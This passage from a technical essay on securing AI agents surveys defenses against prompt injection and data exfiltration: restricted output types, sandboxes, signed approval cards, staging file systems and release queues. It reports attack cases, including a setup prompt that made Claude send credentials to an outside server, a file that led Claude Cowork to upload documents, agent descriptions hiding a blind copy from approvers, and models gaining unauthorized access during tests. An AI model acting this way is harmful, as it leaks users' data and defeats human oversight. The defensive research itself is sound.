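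Restricted types can also protect an agent from the text it reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one model reads untrusted text and another chooses actions. The reading model can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In a shopping agent, for example, it reduces each product review to two integers, one of which scores the reviewer's support for the product from 0 to 10. The success rate of prompt injections fell to zero in all three applications tested, although a dishonest review can still lead to a misleading score.

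Types need limits on how much information they can carry, since an integer of unlimited length could encode an entire message. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for the same reason. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar system for web agents that requires a minimum and maximum for every number.

### Restricted modes and sandboxes

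Commercial products remove channels mainly by restricting network access. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for business versions of ChatGPT in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode "deterministically disables" tools that an attacker could use to extract data, meaning that fixed software rules turn them off whatever the model decides. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research and prevents ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. OpenAI considers these losses worthwhile only for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations.

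OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that where a company manages its employees' accounts, connected apps keep working even in this mode unless an administrator turns them off. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable a write action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see its side effect. A note in a private calendar might pass this test, while a comment on a public web page would fail it. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents every leak, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent.

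OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that in Codex cloud tasks, setup scripts run with full internet access, but the connection is off by default once the agent takes over. Users can turn it on for chosen domains only, and can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only read data. Both limits leave gaps, because a GET request can carry private data in its address, and OpenAI's preset list of about 70 common domains includes github.com, where anyone can open an account. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex app, command-line tool and editor extension also keep network access off by default.

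The link check described earlier, which relies on an index of public addresses, is a narrower form of removal. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement, but an agent can still leak data through its choice of which public addresses to visit. To limit this leak, the post suggests caching each page for a few minutes so that repeated requests for the same address don't reach the site.

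Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. The boundary applies to the running program rather than the text of the command, so it also covers code hidden in a routine-looking setup script. Users have to turn the sandbox on.

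By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold passwords. Users can block access to these files or, on Linux, give the command a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real password only in requests to approved servers. Both methods remove the secret rather than the channel, so they help even if the designer has overlooked a channel.

Anthropic turned to such limits partly because users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and grew less attentive as they saw more of them. The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. A test in February 2026 gave Anthropic another reason. A researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told Claude to send login credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defenses had nothing unusual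 to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

An approved destination can become a channel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with restricted access to the real one. The machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to those servers under an attacker's account. The proxy that filtered the machine's traffic allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now regards each entry on a list of approved domains as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves everything its servers can do. The repaired proxy passes only requests that carry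 the virtual machine's own session token.

Designers also need to check that a channel they have removed is gone. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends asking the agent to run commands that the sandbox should block. This check matters because Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

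### The command line

Narrow tools achieve little if the agent can also use a command line. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't prevent network access if the agent can still run shell commands, since programs such as `curl` can reach any address. A text rule against `curl` is no more reliable than the earlier one against `rm`.

A designer could remove the shell entirely. In Claude Code, one rule hides it from the model. But this can make agents much less capable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared office-work agents that had a shell, predefined tools or both. On one benchmark, agents with only a shell scored 24.6 points higher than those with only predefined tools, doing better in 161 of 348 comparisons and worse in 15. On another, APEX-Agents, they scored 6.2 points higher. Adding the predefined tools to the shell made no clear difference on either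 benchmark.

These results give developers a strong reason to provide a shell, but a shell opens most of the channels that narrow tools are meant to close. The gap between the two benchmarks suggests that how much performance an agent loses without a shell depends heavily on the work. An agent that only sends monthly reports would probably lose none.

If an agent does need a shell, it is better to put the shell in a sandbox with no network access and keep the narrow email tool as the only way out. The agent can then run any program on the sales figures, but it can send the results only to an approved contact. The sandbox now enforces the restriction that previously came from limiting the list of tools.

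The boundary has to cover everything the agent can start. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools or local MCP servers. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside, and if an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without a permission prompt. Users can turn off these retries. They can also bring the other tools within the boundary by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

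Shared files are harder to deal with. A sandboxed script can save customer data in the project folder, and an automation outside the sandbox may later publish that folder. Lampson's example of a service that leaves a file for its owner to collect works the same way. To prevent this, the designer has to control what happens to the agent's files after the agent finishes.

### Copies that serve oversight

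Some organizations want agents to have the BCC field that this position would remove. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers customers' emails. In August 2026 a user posted a request, *Allow CC and BCC recipients to be added to Fin's outbound email* (2026), for fixed addresses that would receive a copy of every reply Fin sends. Human staff can already copy in a colleague or a compliance mailbox, but that process doesn't cover Fin's replies. The user wanted a record for investigations and compliance reviews that could be searched in Outlook without access to Intercom.

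This is only one request, but the need is reasonable, and the designer can meet it without giving the agent a Bcc field. An administrator sets the Bcc address, and the harness adds it to every message. Because the agent can't choose the address, it can't use the copy to send information to anyone else. The approval screen should still display the address so that reviewers can distinguish an authorized compliance copy from one that a malicious tool added.

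Isolation can also interfere directly with oversight, so a company that removes one channel may lose the means of noticing another. The virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork shut out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Fixed menus are also too restrictive for some jobs. Nylas acknowledges that a list of approved recipients would block legitimate messages from a sales agent that writes to new prospects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that although predefined commands make a file-organizing assistant immune to prompt injection, they take away most of its ability to interpret loosely worded requests. If Ruth writes back with a question about the March figures, the agent can't answer it with any of the eight templates.

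An agent that can write freely can hide information in what it writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a draft reply could contain private data in non-printing characters, which even a vigilant user might miss. The harness can strip out those characters, but the agent can still encode information in its choice of ordinary words. Another option is information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks forbidden flows. Under this approach, the agent could write freely only when it has not read anything secret.

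*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* combines removing hidden channels with user review. Its agent first tries to get information through numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers and fixed options. If it declares the task impossible under those limits, it can ask for an answer in free text. The user reviews only these free-text answers, sees the agent's question and the untrusted source alongside each one, and can approve, edit or reject each answer.

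## The case for showing reviewers the exact effect before approval

The rebuilt email tool is safe largely because the agent can do so little with it. A designer could require approval rather than remove capabilities. The agent could then write its own emails, send them to any address, and include a blind copy if the work calls for one, but nothing would run until an approver had seen exactly what was about to run.

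Showing reviewers the exact effect before approval requires trusted rendering and effect binding. Trusted rendering means that code the agent cannot influence generates the approval screen from the exact action to be run. Without it, a reviewer may read "send the March report to Ruth" and approve an email that also goes to a stranger. Effect binding ties the approval to the action shown, so that nothing else can run under it. Without it, the agent may send a different email from the one the reviewer approved.

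*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares an approval to the second factor in a login, such as a code on the user's phone. The code helps only if a thief who has the password can't also get the code. Likewise, an approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent can't produce the approval itself. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails this test, because anyone who can write in that chat can supply it.

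### What you see is what you sign

Both requirements come from older work on digital signatures, where engineers call the goal "what you see is what you sign". On paper, the signature is on the same sheet as the text, but a computer signs a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, while the person looks at a program's picture of that file. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. Whoever controls the program that displays the file therefore controls what signers believe they are signing.

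When a citizen uses Estonia's national ID card to sign a document through a web browser, the service provider sends only the document's digest, and the citizen signs it without a secure display of the document. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* calls this blind signing. The system has binding without trusted rendering, because the signature fits exactly one document but the citizen can't check which one. A dishonest provider could therefore obtain a valid signature on something the citizen would have refused to sign.

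European payment law requires companies both to show payers what they are approving and to tie the approval to it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets a rule called dynamic linking for remote payments. The payment company must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both. Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code, and the company may accept each code only once. The company must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage. The rule doesn't prescribe a technology, and according to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's device.

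The law is also starting to matter for agents that shop. On October 29, 2026, the Council of the EU adopted its position on a successor regulation, which is not yet law. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that under this text a purchase the customer asked an agent to make still counts as the customer's own payment, so it could not skip authentication by being classed as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT).

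The analogy with payment checks has limits. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) call such checks the closest precedent for their own approval design for agents, but note that a bank customer deals directly with a trusted app. An agent's user instead responds to a request from a program that may have been hijacked. A payment also has two details that matter most, the payee and the amount, while an email has many. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that showed only those two details. With a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks things, 20% of attacks got through, compared with 6% when the screen showed every argument.

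### From tool call to signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU) to test these ideas. It puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs on a separate computer that the agent can reach only by sending requests, and it holds the passwords and keys for the mail server and other services. The agent holds only a token that identifies its session.

Suppose the agent asks to email the March report to Ruth. The gateway first rewrites the tool call in a standard (canonical) form, so that calls that differ only in spelling become identical. For example, it puts email addresses in lower case and turns file paths into full paths. It denies any call that contains an argument not on the tool's closed list. It then produces the effect descriptor, Δ, which records the tool, the kind of effect, every argument with its type, every recipient, the user and session,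 and an expiry time. The agent may attach an explanation, but this never becomes part of Δ.

The gateway then calculates the descriptor's digest,

h = H(Δ),

where H is SHA-256, a standard function for making such fingerprints. Changing one character of Ruth's address would give a completely different h.

Next, the gateway checks Δ against a written policy, which allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier. It writes an approval card from the stored descriptor and sends it directly to the user's phone. The card's title names every recipient, including any in the Bcc field, and the body lists the arguments. Invisible characters appear as codes with a warning. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box labeled as untrusted.

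To approve, the user unlocks a passkey, a private key held on the phone. The phone signs a challenge,

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g),

in which the tag is a fixed label, id identifies this approval, n is a number used only once, and g is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. Because h is part of the challenge, the signature covers this email and no other. Anyone with the matching public key can check it later.

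The agent now repeats its request and includes the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the descriptor it stored at the start. It does not need the arguments again, so the agent cannot change them. If the agent sends arguments anyway and their digest differs from h, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. Each of these steps adds only a few milliseconds, apart from the time the person takes to decide.

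Users can also tick "allow similar" to permit later calls without a new card. The gateway writes this permission itself. It lets amounts vary up to a cap and free text vary within a length limit, but keeps every other argument fixed, including recipients, accounts and file paths.

ASU's main contribution is its measurements. Its parts are not new, as Kodathala and colleagues say themselves. In the earlier SUDP design, the user also signs one exact operation, and a separate custodian performs it so that the agent never holds the password or key. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another gate that puts each action in canonical form and runs it only with authority for that same action.

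### Why two different actions need two different cards

The digest tells the computer which action the user approved, but the user decides by reading the card. Suppose a harmless action and a harmful one produce the same card. The user judges the card correctly for the harmless action, the phone signs the digest of the harmful one, and the signature is perfectly genuine. To rule this out, the card must satisfy

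card(Δ₁) = card(Δ₂) implies Δ₁ = Δ₂.

This is the earlier condition for visible effects, applied to an approval screen.

Existing designs break this rule. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through a form. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both ran after the user accepted. MCP's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so developers who follow it should avoid the problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a milder version of the same problem. Its signature covers the payee's identifier, but a sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two payees can look the same.

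ASU shows each value's type and puts text in quotation marks, so reviewers can tell the setting *true* from the word "true". Names that the agent chose for its arguments appear only in their own section, where reviewers can't mistake them for the gateway's labels. The card also prints the digest, a string of 64 characters. The digest alone would make any two cards differ, but nobody can judge an email from it, so the readable parts have to differ too.

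### Tests with models and simulated people

Every approver in the experiments below was either a language model, which some deployed agents already use for this job, or a short program that imitates a person with assumed error rates. The results therefore concern the information a screen gives an approver. Because no human approvers took part, the experiments don't measure how often people notice that information. That has to be judged from the evidence on human reviewers.

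In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a blind copy to an outside address and described the email accurately except for the copy. Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 current models from nine vendors. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the trusted card. After reading the description, one model wrote that "the action matches the user's request exactly". It refused the request when shown the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

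The full set contained 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious, such as a large payment the user had requested. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the card. Every model improved, and the weakest refused 90% with the card. The gain was largest where the description left out the harmful part, as with the blind copy, because an approver couldn't detect it from the description. The refusal rate with the card was lowest, at 88%, when the harmful value was visible but plausible, because some models accepted it.

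The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, although they had refused none when judging from the description. Much of this came from the test materials, because the researchers had filled message bodies with markers such as "<report placeholder>" to avoid using real content. The models objected to these markers in 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, and without those refusals the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't account for the better catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss. Even so, a fuller card gives an approver more to object to, including the many harmless oddities in real emails.

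The tests with simulated approvers help separate the effect of binding from that of rendering. Four scripted attacks began after the user had approved something and targeted effect binding, single use or the limits of a standing permission. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a session instead of an exact action, but none succeeded against ASU.

Binding does not help a user who approves the wrong action. In 609 cases built from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested something else. A program that compared the screen with the task let through 54% of these requests when the agent had written the screen and 3% when the gateway had. A second program accepted the agent's explanation whenever one appeared. With ASU's card, it also let through 54% of the requests, but only 5% after the researchers removed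 the explanation box. The language models' decisions were almost identical with and without the box. Until someone tests the box on people, leaving it out looks like the safer choice.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a web browser operated by an agent. The card takes the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, and appears in the browser's own frame, which a web page cannot alter. The browser then compares the outgoing request with the approved values. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step, in 72% with a prompt based on the page's own labels, and in none with the card. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card as without it. The approver was a script that denied every action the card marked as high risk, so the result shows that the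 system flagged or stopped each attack, though a tired person might have approved some of them.

Kodathala and colleagues also checked ASU's protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a security protocol or finds an attack on it. The central result is that if Δ runs, the user approved Δ beforehand. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The user decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
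- Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey.
- The page on the phone honestly shows the card that belongs to the challenge, because the phone signs the challenge without displaying it.

Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers dropped any one of these. The first assumption is about people, and no proof can establish it.

### Approvals in ten agent runtimes

Most developers use the approval step that comes with their runtime, the software library that runs their agent, rather than building a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, nine by running code against them and one, OpenClaw, by reading its released files. They could measure effect binding in eight. "Not after a rollback" means that the action ran twice on one approval after someone restored the agent to an earlier saved state.

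| Runtime | Only the approved action can run | One approval runs one action | Limits on repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Not after a rollback | None |
| AutoGen (code approval) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable | None |
| Google ADK | Yes, unless someone can edit the stored session | Not after a rollback | None |
| LangGraph | No | Not after a rollback | None |
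| Agno | No | Not after a rollback | None |
| Pydantic AI | No | Not after a rollback | None |
| CrewAI (tool-call hook) | No, though the gap is minor | Yes | Not tested |

In the four runtimes that failed the binding test, other code could change the arguments between approval and execution. An earlier report described this fault in Agno up to version 3.0.9. The researchers still found it in version 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

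The runtimes handled rendering worse than binding. Every runtime with structured arguments left the approval screen to the developer, and only OpenClaw supplied a card that made invisible characters visible and limited text length. The researchers also judged from the documentation that none of the runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

These results describe default settings. A careful developer can close several of the gaps, for instance by showing the full arguments and letting only a trusted service resume a paused agent. The audit also leaves out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor; the researchers wrote test procedures for these tools but did not run them. Outside the ten runtimes, they found effect binding already working well in the Agent Payments Protocol and in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which rejected every action that had changed after approval.

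### What an exact card leaves open

Even when a card is accurate, the approver may be worn down. ASU limits each session to one waiting card and six calls a minute, and locks out an agent after three denials. Without such limits, an agent that kept sending harmful requests always got the simulated person to approve one. With them, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, depending on the policy. The limits give the agent fewer attempts, but the approver can still wrongly approve one of them.

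Prompting reviewers less often lets some attacks through without review. Kodathala and colleagues simulated users who grow more careless with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when users were prompted about everything and in 62% when they were prompted about nothing. Prompting only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of those successes were actions that the policy now allowed without a prompt. The exact figures depend on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire.

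The phone, ASU's most distinctive part, made no measurable difference. A version that showed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a signature, matched the full design in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed only because the simpler version didn't offer "allow similar". This is unsurprising, since none of the attacks tampered with the computer's display. A phone is worth having if an attacker might control that computer, or if the company will later need to prove who approved what. For an office assistant on a well-protected machine, a trusted window on the same screen may be enough.

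Approval also cannot protect against effects that the policy allows, because the user never sees a card for them. The 3% of AgentDojo attacks that got past ASU's card all relied on such effects, for example fetching a web page. In another simulation, the attack succeeded every time when the policy limited only the size of each payment, and never when the policy also limited the total. The European payment rule similarly exempts remote payments of up to €30 from the full check only while the payments since the last check stay within €100 in total or five in number.

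Even when the policy requires approval for every call, reviewers approve or reject the calls one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete a workflow the user has forbidden. The proposed remedy is a screen that shows the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones.

ASU's card also shows the exact call, which can differ from the call's effect. If a tool's own code adds a recipient, as in postmark-mcp, that recipient is not in the call and so cannot appear on the card. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), whose gateway checks an agent's stated reasons against facts held on a server, likewise excludes malicious code inside an authorized tool from its guarantee. Commands pose the same problem. ASU warns the user when a command contains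 code in its text, but a card for `python3 setup.py` would not list the files the script will change. To list them reliably, the harness would have to run the script first, somewhere its changes don't yet affect the real files.

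## The case for holding changes back until someone has reviewed them

With staging, a reviewer can see what `python3 setup.py` changes instead of having to predict it. The harness runs the command but keeps its changes in a holding area until someone commits them, which here means applying them to the real files.

*GoEX* (2024) proposed an early form of this idea, called "post-facto validation", in which people judge an action's outcome instead of approving the action beforehand. To make this safe, it suggested letting users undo actions and limiting the damage where they can't. Staging is more cautious because the review comes before the changes take effect.

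Holding changes back also requires the reviewer's attention at a more convenient time. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on posts by users of an agent called OpenClaw, found that checks before or after a run were little burden to people. Users objected to answering questions during a run, particularly about steps they had already approved.

### How YoloFS holds changes

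After studying 290 reports of file misuse, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system. Every shell command from the agent runs inside YoloFS, so it catches a deletion whether the command uses `rm` or Python.

When a command opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file into the holding area and the command edits the copy. A deletion only marks the file as absent. The agent sees the changed files and can keep building and testing with them, while the originals stay on the disk.

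YoloFS keeps a journal of each change and what was there before. After every command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, modified or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still see what went wrong.

When the agent finishes, the user reads a list of the net changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own work because the kernel, the core of the operating system, rejects commit requests from programs running inside YoloFS.

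### From six system calls to a short list

Programs change files through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a folder `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`, and the agent's commands make six calls.

| System call | What YoloFS does |
|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | Puts an empty staged file at `a/x` |
| Write new text to `a/x` | Writes the text to the staged file, with no new journal entry |
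| Delete `a/y` | Marks `a/y` as absent |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Moves the staged file to `a/y` and marks `a/x` as absent |
| Create a folder `c` | Adds a staged folder |
| Rename `a` to `c/b` | Points `c/b` to the original folder and marks `a` as absent |

The agent now sees `y` and `z` in the folder `c/b`, but on the real disk `a` still holds its three original files. To prepare the review, YoloFS replays the journal and compares the result with the disk. The user sees that `a` has become `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The list omits intermediate steps, such as the fact that the new `y` was originally `x`, but the journal still has them.

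### Why git is not enough

Git can also show and undo changes, but it tracks only chosen files inside one project's repository. Programmers often set it to ignore large files and files that contain passwords, so an agent can damage these without git showing a change. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can overwrite or delete.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five kinds of agent failure and compared how well git and their own staging system recovered from them. After git's restore and reset commands, a median of 73 differences from the original files remained, and the follow-up check failed in all 15 trials. Deleting untracked files as well raised the number of passes to 12. The remaining failures came from changed file permissions, which git didn't restore. Their system passed all 15 trials.

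Tools built to undo an agent's changes can also miss some of them. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's workspace to an earlier state but does not restore empty folders or most permission settings. The system also does not undo network requests or calls to outside services.

### Tests with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In three tasks, the agent could read the harmful script directly. In five, the command reached the script through one or more other files, and in the last three, the harmful code was a compiled program with no source code available. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, and its instructions did not mention looking for damage.

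Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing. Codex asked for permission to run each command outside its sandbox, but its prompts showed only the command, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

With YoloFS, the real files survived in all 11 tasks. In eight of them, the agent read the list of changes, recognized the damage and went back to the previous snapshot. When a linter, a program that should only check code for mistakes, deleted two files, the agent wrote that "this seems unusual for a linting tool".

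In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent took this for normal deployment.
- An installer replaced the project's settings with defaults, which the agent considered safe.
- A program for repairing settings reset two files, and the agent took the new contents for repairs.

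How well the cause was hidden seems to have mattered less than whether the damage looked like part of the job. The agent could have read the deployment script, while it caught the damage in both tasks with the longest chains of files. In all three cases the changes were still in the holding area, where a user could have rejected them. But no users took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many would have rejected them.

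The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small partly to make unexpected effects easier to detect. A reviewer can easily spot one deleted file in a list of four changes, but real work can produce far longer lists. In the researchers' speed test, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files.

### Routine work

A second experiment tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Each of its 112 tasks required one operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file, inside the project, outside it or through a link to another location. A script answered the permission requests and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

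| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

These counts include only requests that the agent had to wait for, so they leave out the final review. YoloFS moves some of the user's work to the end, and the experiment doesn't show how much work it saves overall. YoloFS slowed operations only slightly. Reading and writing staged files ran within 2% of normal speed, and a realistic work session on the Linux kernel took only 3.5 seconds longer, all of it during the final commit.

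Holding changes back may reduce prompts further on long jobs. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent its own copy of a project and asks for approval mainly when the agent wants to commit. Zhao evaluated it on 28,087 tool calls from the logs of 52 real coding sessions. The system needed a prompt for 1.12% of calls, compared with 28.54% under a list of pre-approved commands and 53.31% when every change needed approval.

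### Problems at the moment of commit

The real files may change while the agent's version waits for review. Aegis OS therefore compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and merges edits that don't overlap.

The same problem affects undoing a change later. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

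Committed files can also have delayed effects because other programs run build scripts and git hooks automatically. Aegis OS applies extra checks to these files. In Zhao's tests, which included attempts to plant code in build files, all 80 attacks succeeded without Aegis OS and none succeeded with it.

### Checking a database before it saves

Databases have long offered a form of staging called a transaction, a group of changes that the database saves or cancels as a whole. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses transactions to compare what someone approved with what a command does.

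Suppose a manager approves a command that marks an invoice as paid. The database has a trigger, a rule that adds a notification when the invoice changes. The command doesn't mention the notification, so even an approval card that reproduced the command exactly would not show it. The researchers' system, EffectMatch, runs the command in an open transaction, lists the resulting changes and compares them with the approved ones. It finds the extra notification and cancels both changes.

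The researchers planted faults of this kind in three database tasks. A checker that read only the commands accepted all 27 faulty results, while EffectMatch rejected all 27. Both accepted every correct result. The method requires an advance specification of the permitted changes, which the researchers wrote by hand. It also works only if the system watches every table the command could affect, so EffectMatch refuses to run a command when it finds a route it can't observe or block.

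### Reads that need permission first

Discarding an agent's changes doesn't help if the agent has already read a secret and can pass it on. YoloFS therefore makes some reads wait for the user.

Suppose an agent runs `cargo build` to compile a program, and a malicious component tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. YoloFS pauses the read and shows the user the file's path and the requested operation. The user can allow or deny this one request, or set a rule for the file or its folder. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the request. The agent can't answer for the user or change the rules.

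This means the user must again approve some actions in advance, but they judge access to a named file instead of an opaque command. YoloFS doesn't control network connections, so malicious code could still upload any file the rules let it read, such as the project's source code, unless a sandbox blocks the connection.

### Which actions can people undo?

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

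- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The email to Ruth fails the third condition as soon as it arrives, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Many other tools have the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, found that 203 change something, and labeled 115 of those irreversible. The labels are drafts, and the true number may be higher. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a more severe class and six moved to a milder one.

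A tool's name may not show whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. The tested versions of Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and all three lost text from a rich-text editor.

Other actions allow a partial remedy, which database researchers call compensation. A traveler can cancel a hotel booking, for instance, but may have to pay a fee.

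### Queues for emails and payments

An irreversible action can often wait for review. One OpenClaw user had one rule for outgoing messages: "nothing sends without a human". A queue can enforce this rule by holding messages until someone releases them.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. When an agent books a trip, the hotel reservation goes through immediately, because the agent can use the confirmation and the system can cancel the booking later. The system queues the confirmation email and notifies the agent that the email is waiting. If the flight booking then fails, the system cancels the hotel and discards the email.

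In 500 trials where a fault or a rejected task should have stopped an email, Atomix sent none, and it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of the 500 unwanted emails and could not take them back. Two older methods matched Atomix's result but needed more code for each tool. Atomix depends on correct labels, and 300 unwanted emails went out when the researchers deliberately misclassified the email.

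A queue can also reveal problems that aren't visible in any single action. Cordon tracks which earlier results each queued message depends on. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarize the log and prepare a message for a Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could leak the key. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before release, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so Cordon may do less well against other kinds. Approving every held action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

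To catch the blind copy that postmark-mcp added, a review queue would have to hold the finished message, for example as a draft at the mail provider, rather than the agent's tool call.

The agent must also have no way to send anything except through the queue. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that coding agents can usually reach the user's login credentials when they run commands, so an agent could bypass the queue. Their design, like the ASU gateway, keeps the credential in a separate program that checks the approval before acting. So far they have tested it only on records of past work and synthetic plans.

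An approval can go out of date while an action waits, for example if a supplier is blocked after a manager has approved its payment. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared a single check with continued checking, which follows changes in the situation until the action goes out. In a scripted test, 15 of 23 actions that should have been stopped went ahead with the single check, and one did with continued checking. Continued checking took more of people's time.

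Releasing several actions together is harder. If a task ends with two payments, the second can fail after the first has gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a queue can't solve this without help from the payment services. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept tentative requests, which take effect only when confirmed.

Some requests can't wait in a queue while the agent carries on. A search engine can't answer a question before receiving it, and the agent may need the answer for its next step. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) argues that requests carrying protected data need the same check before release as changes. The designer then has to block the request, ask for approval before it leaves, or let it through and keep a record.

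## The case for recording everything and auditing it

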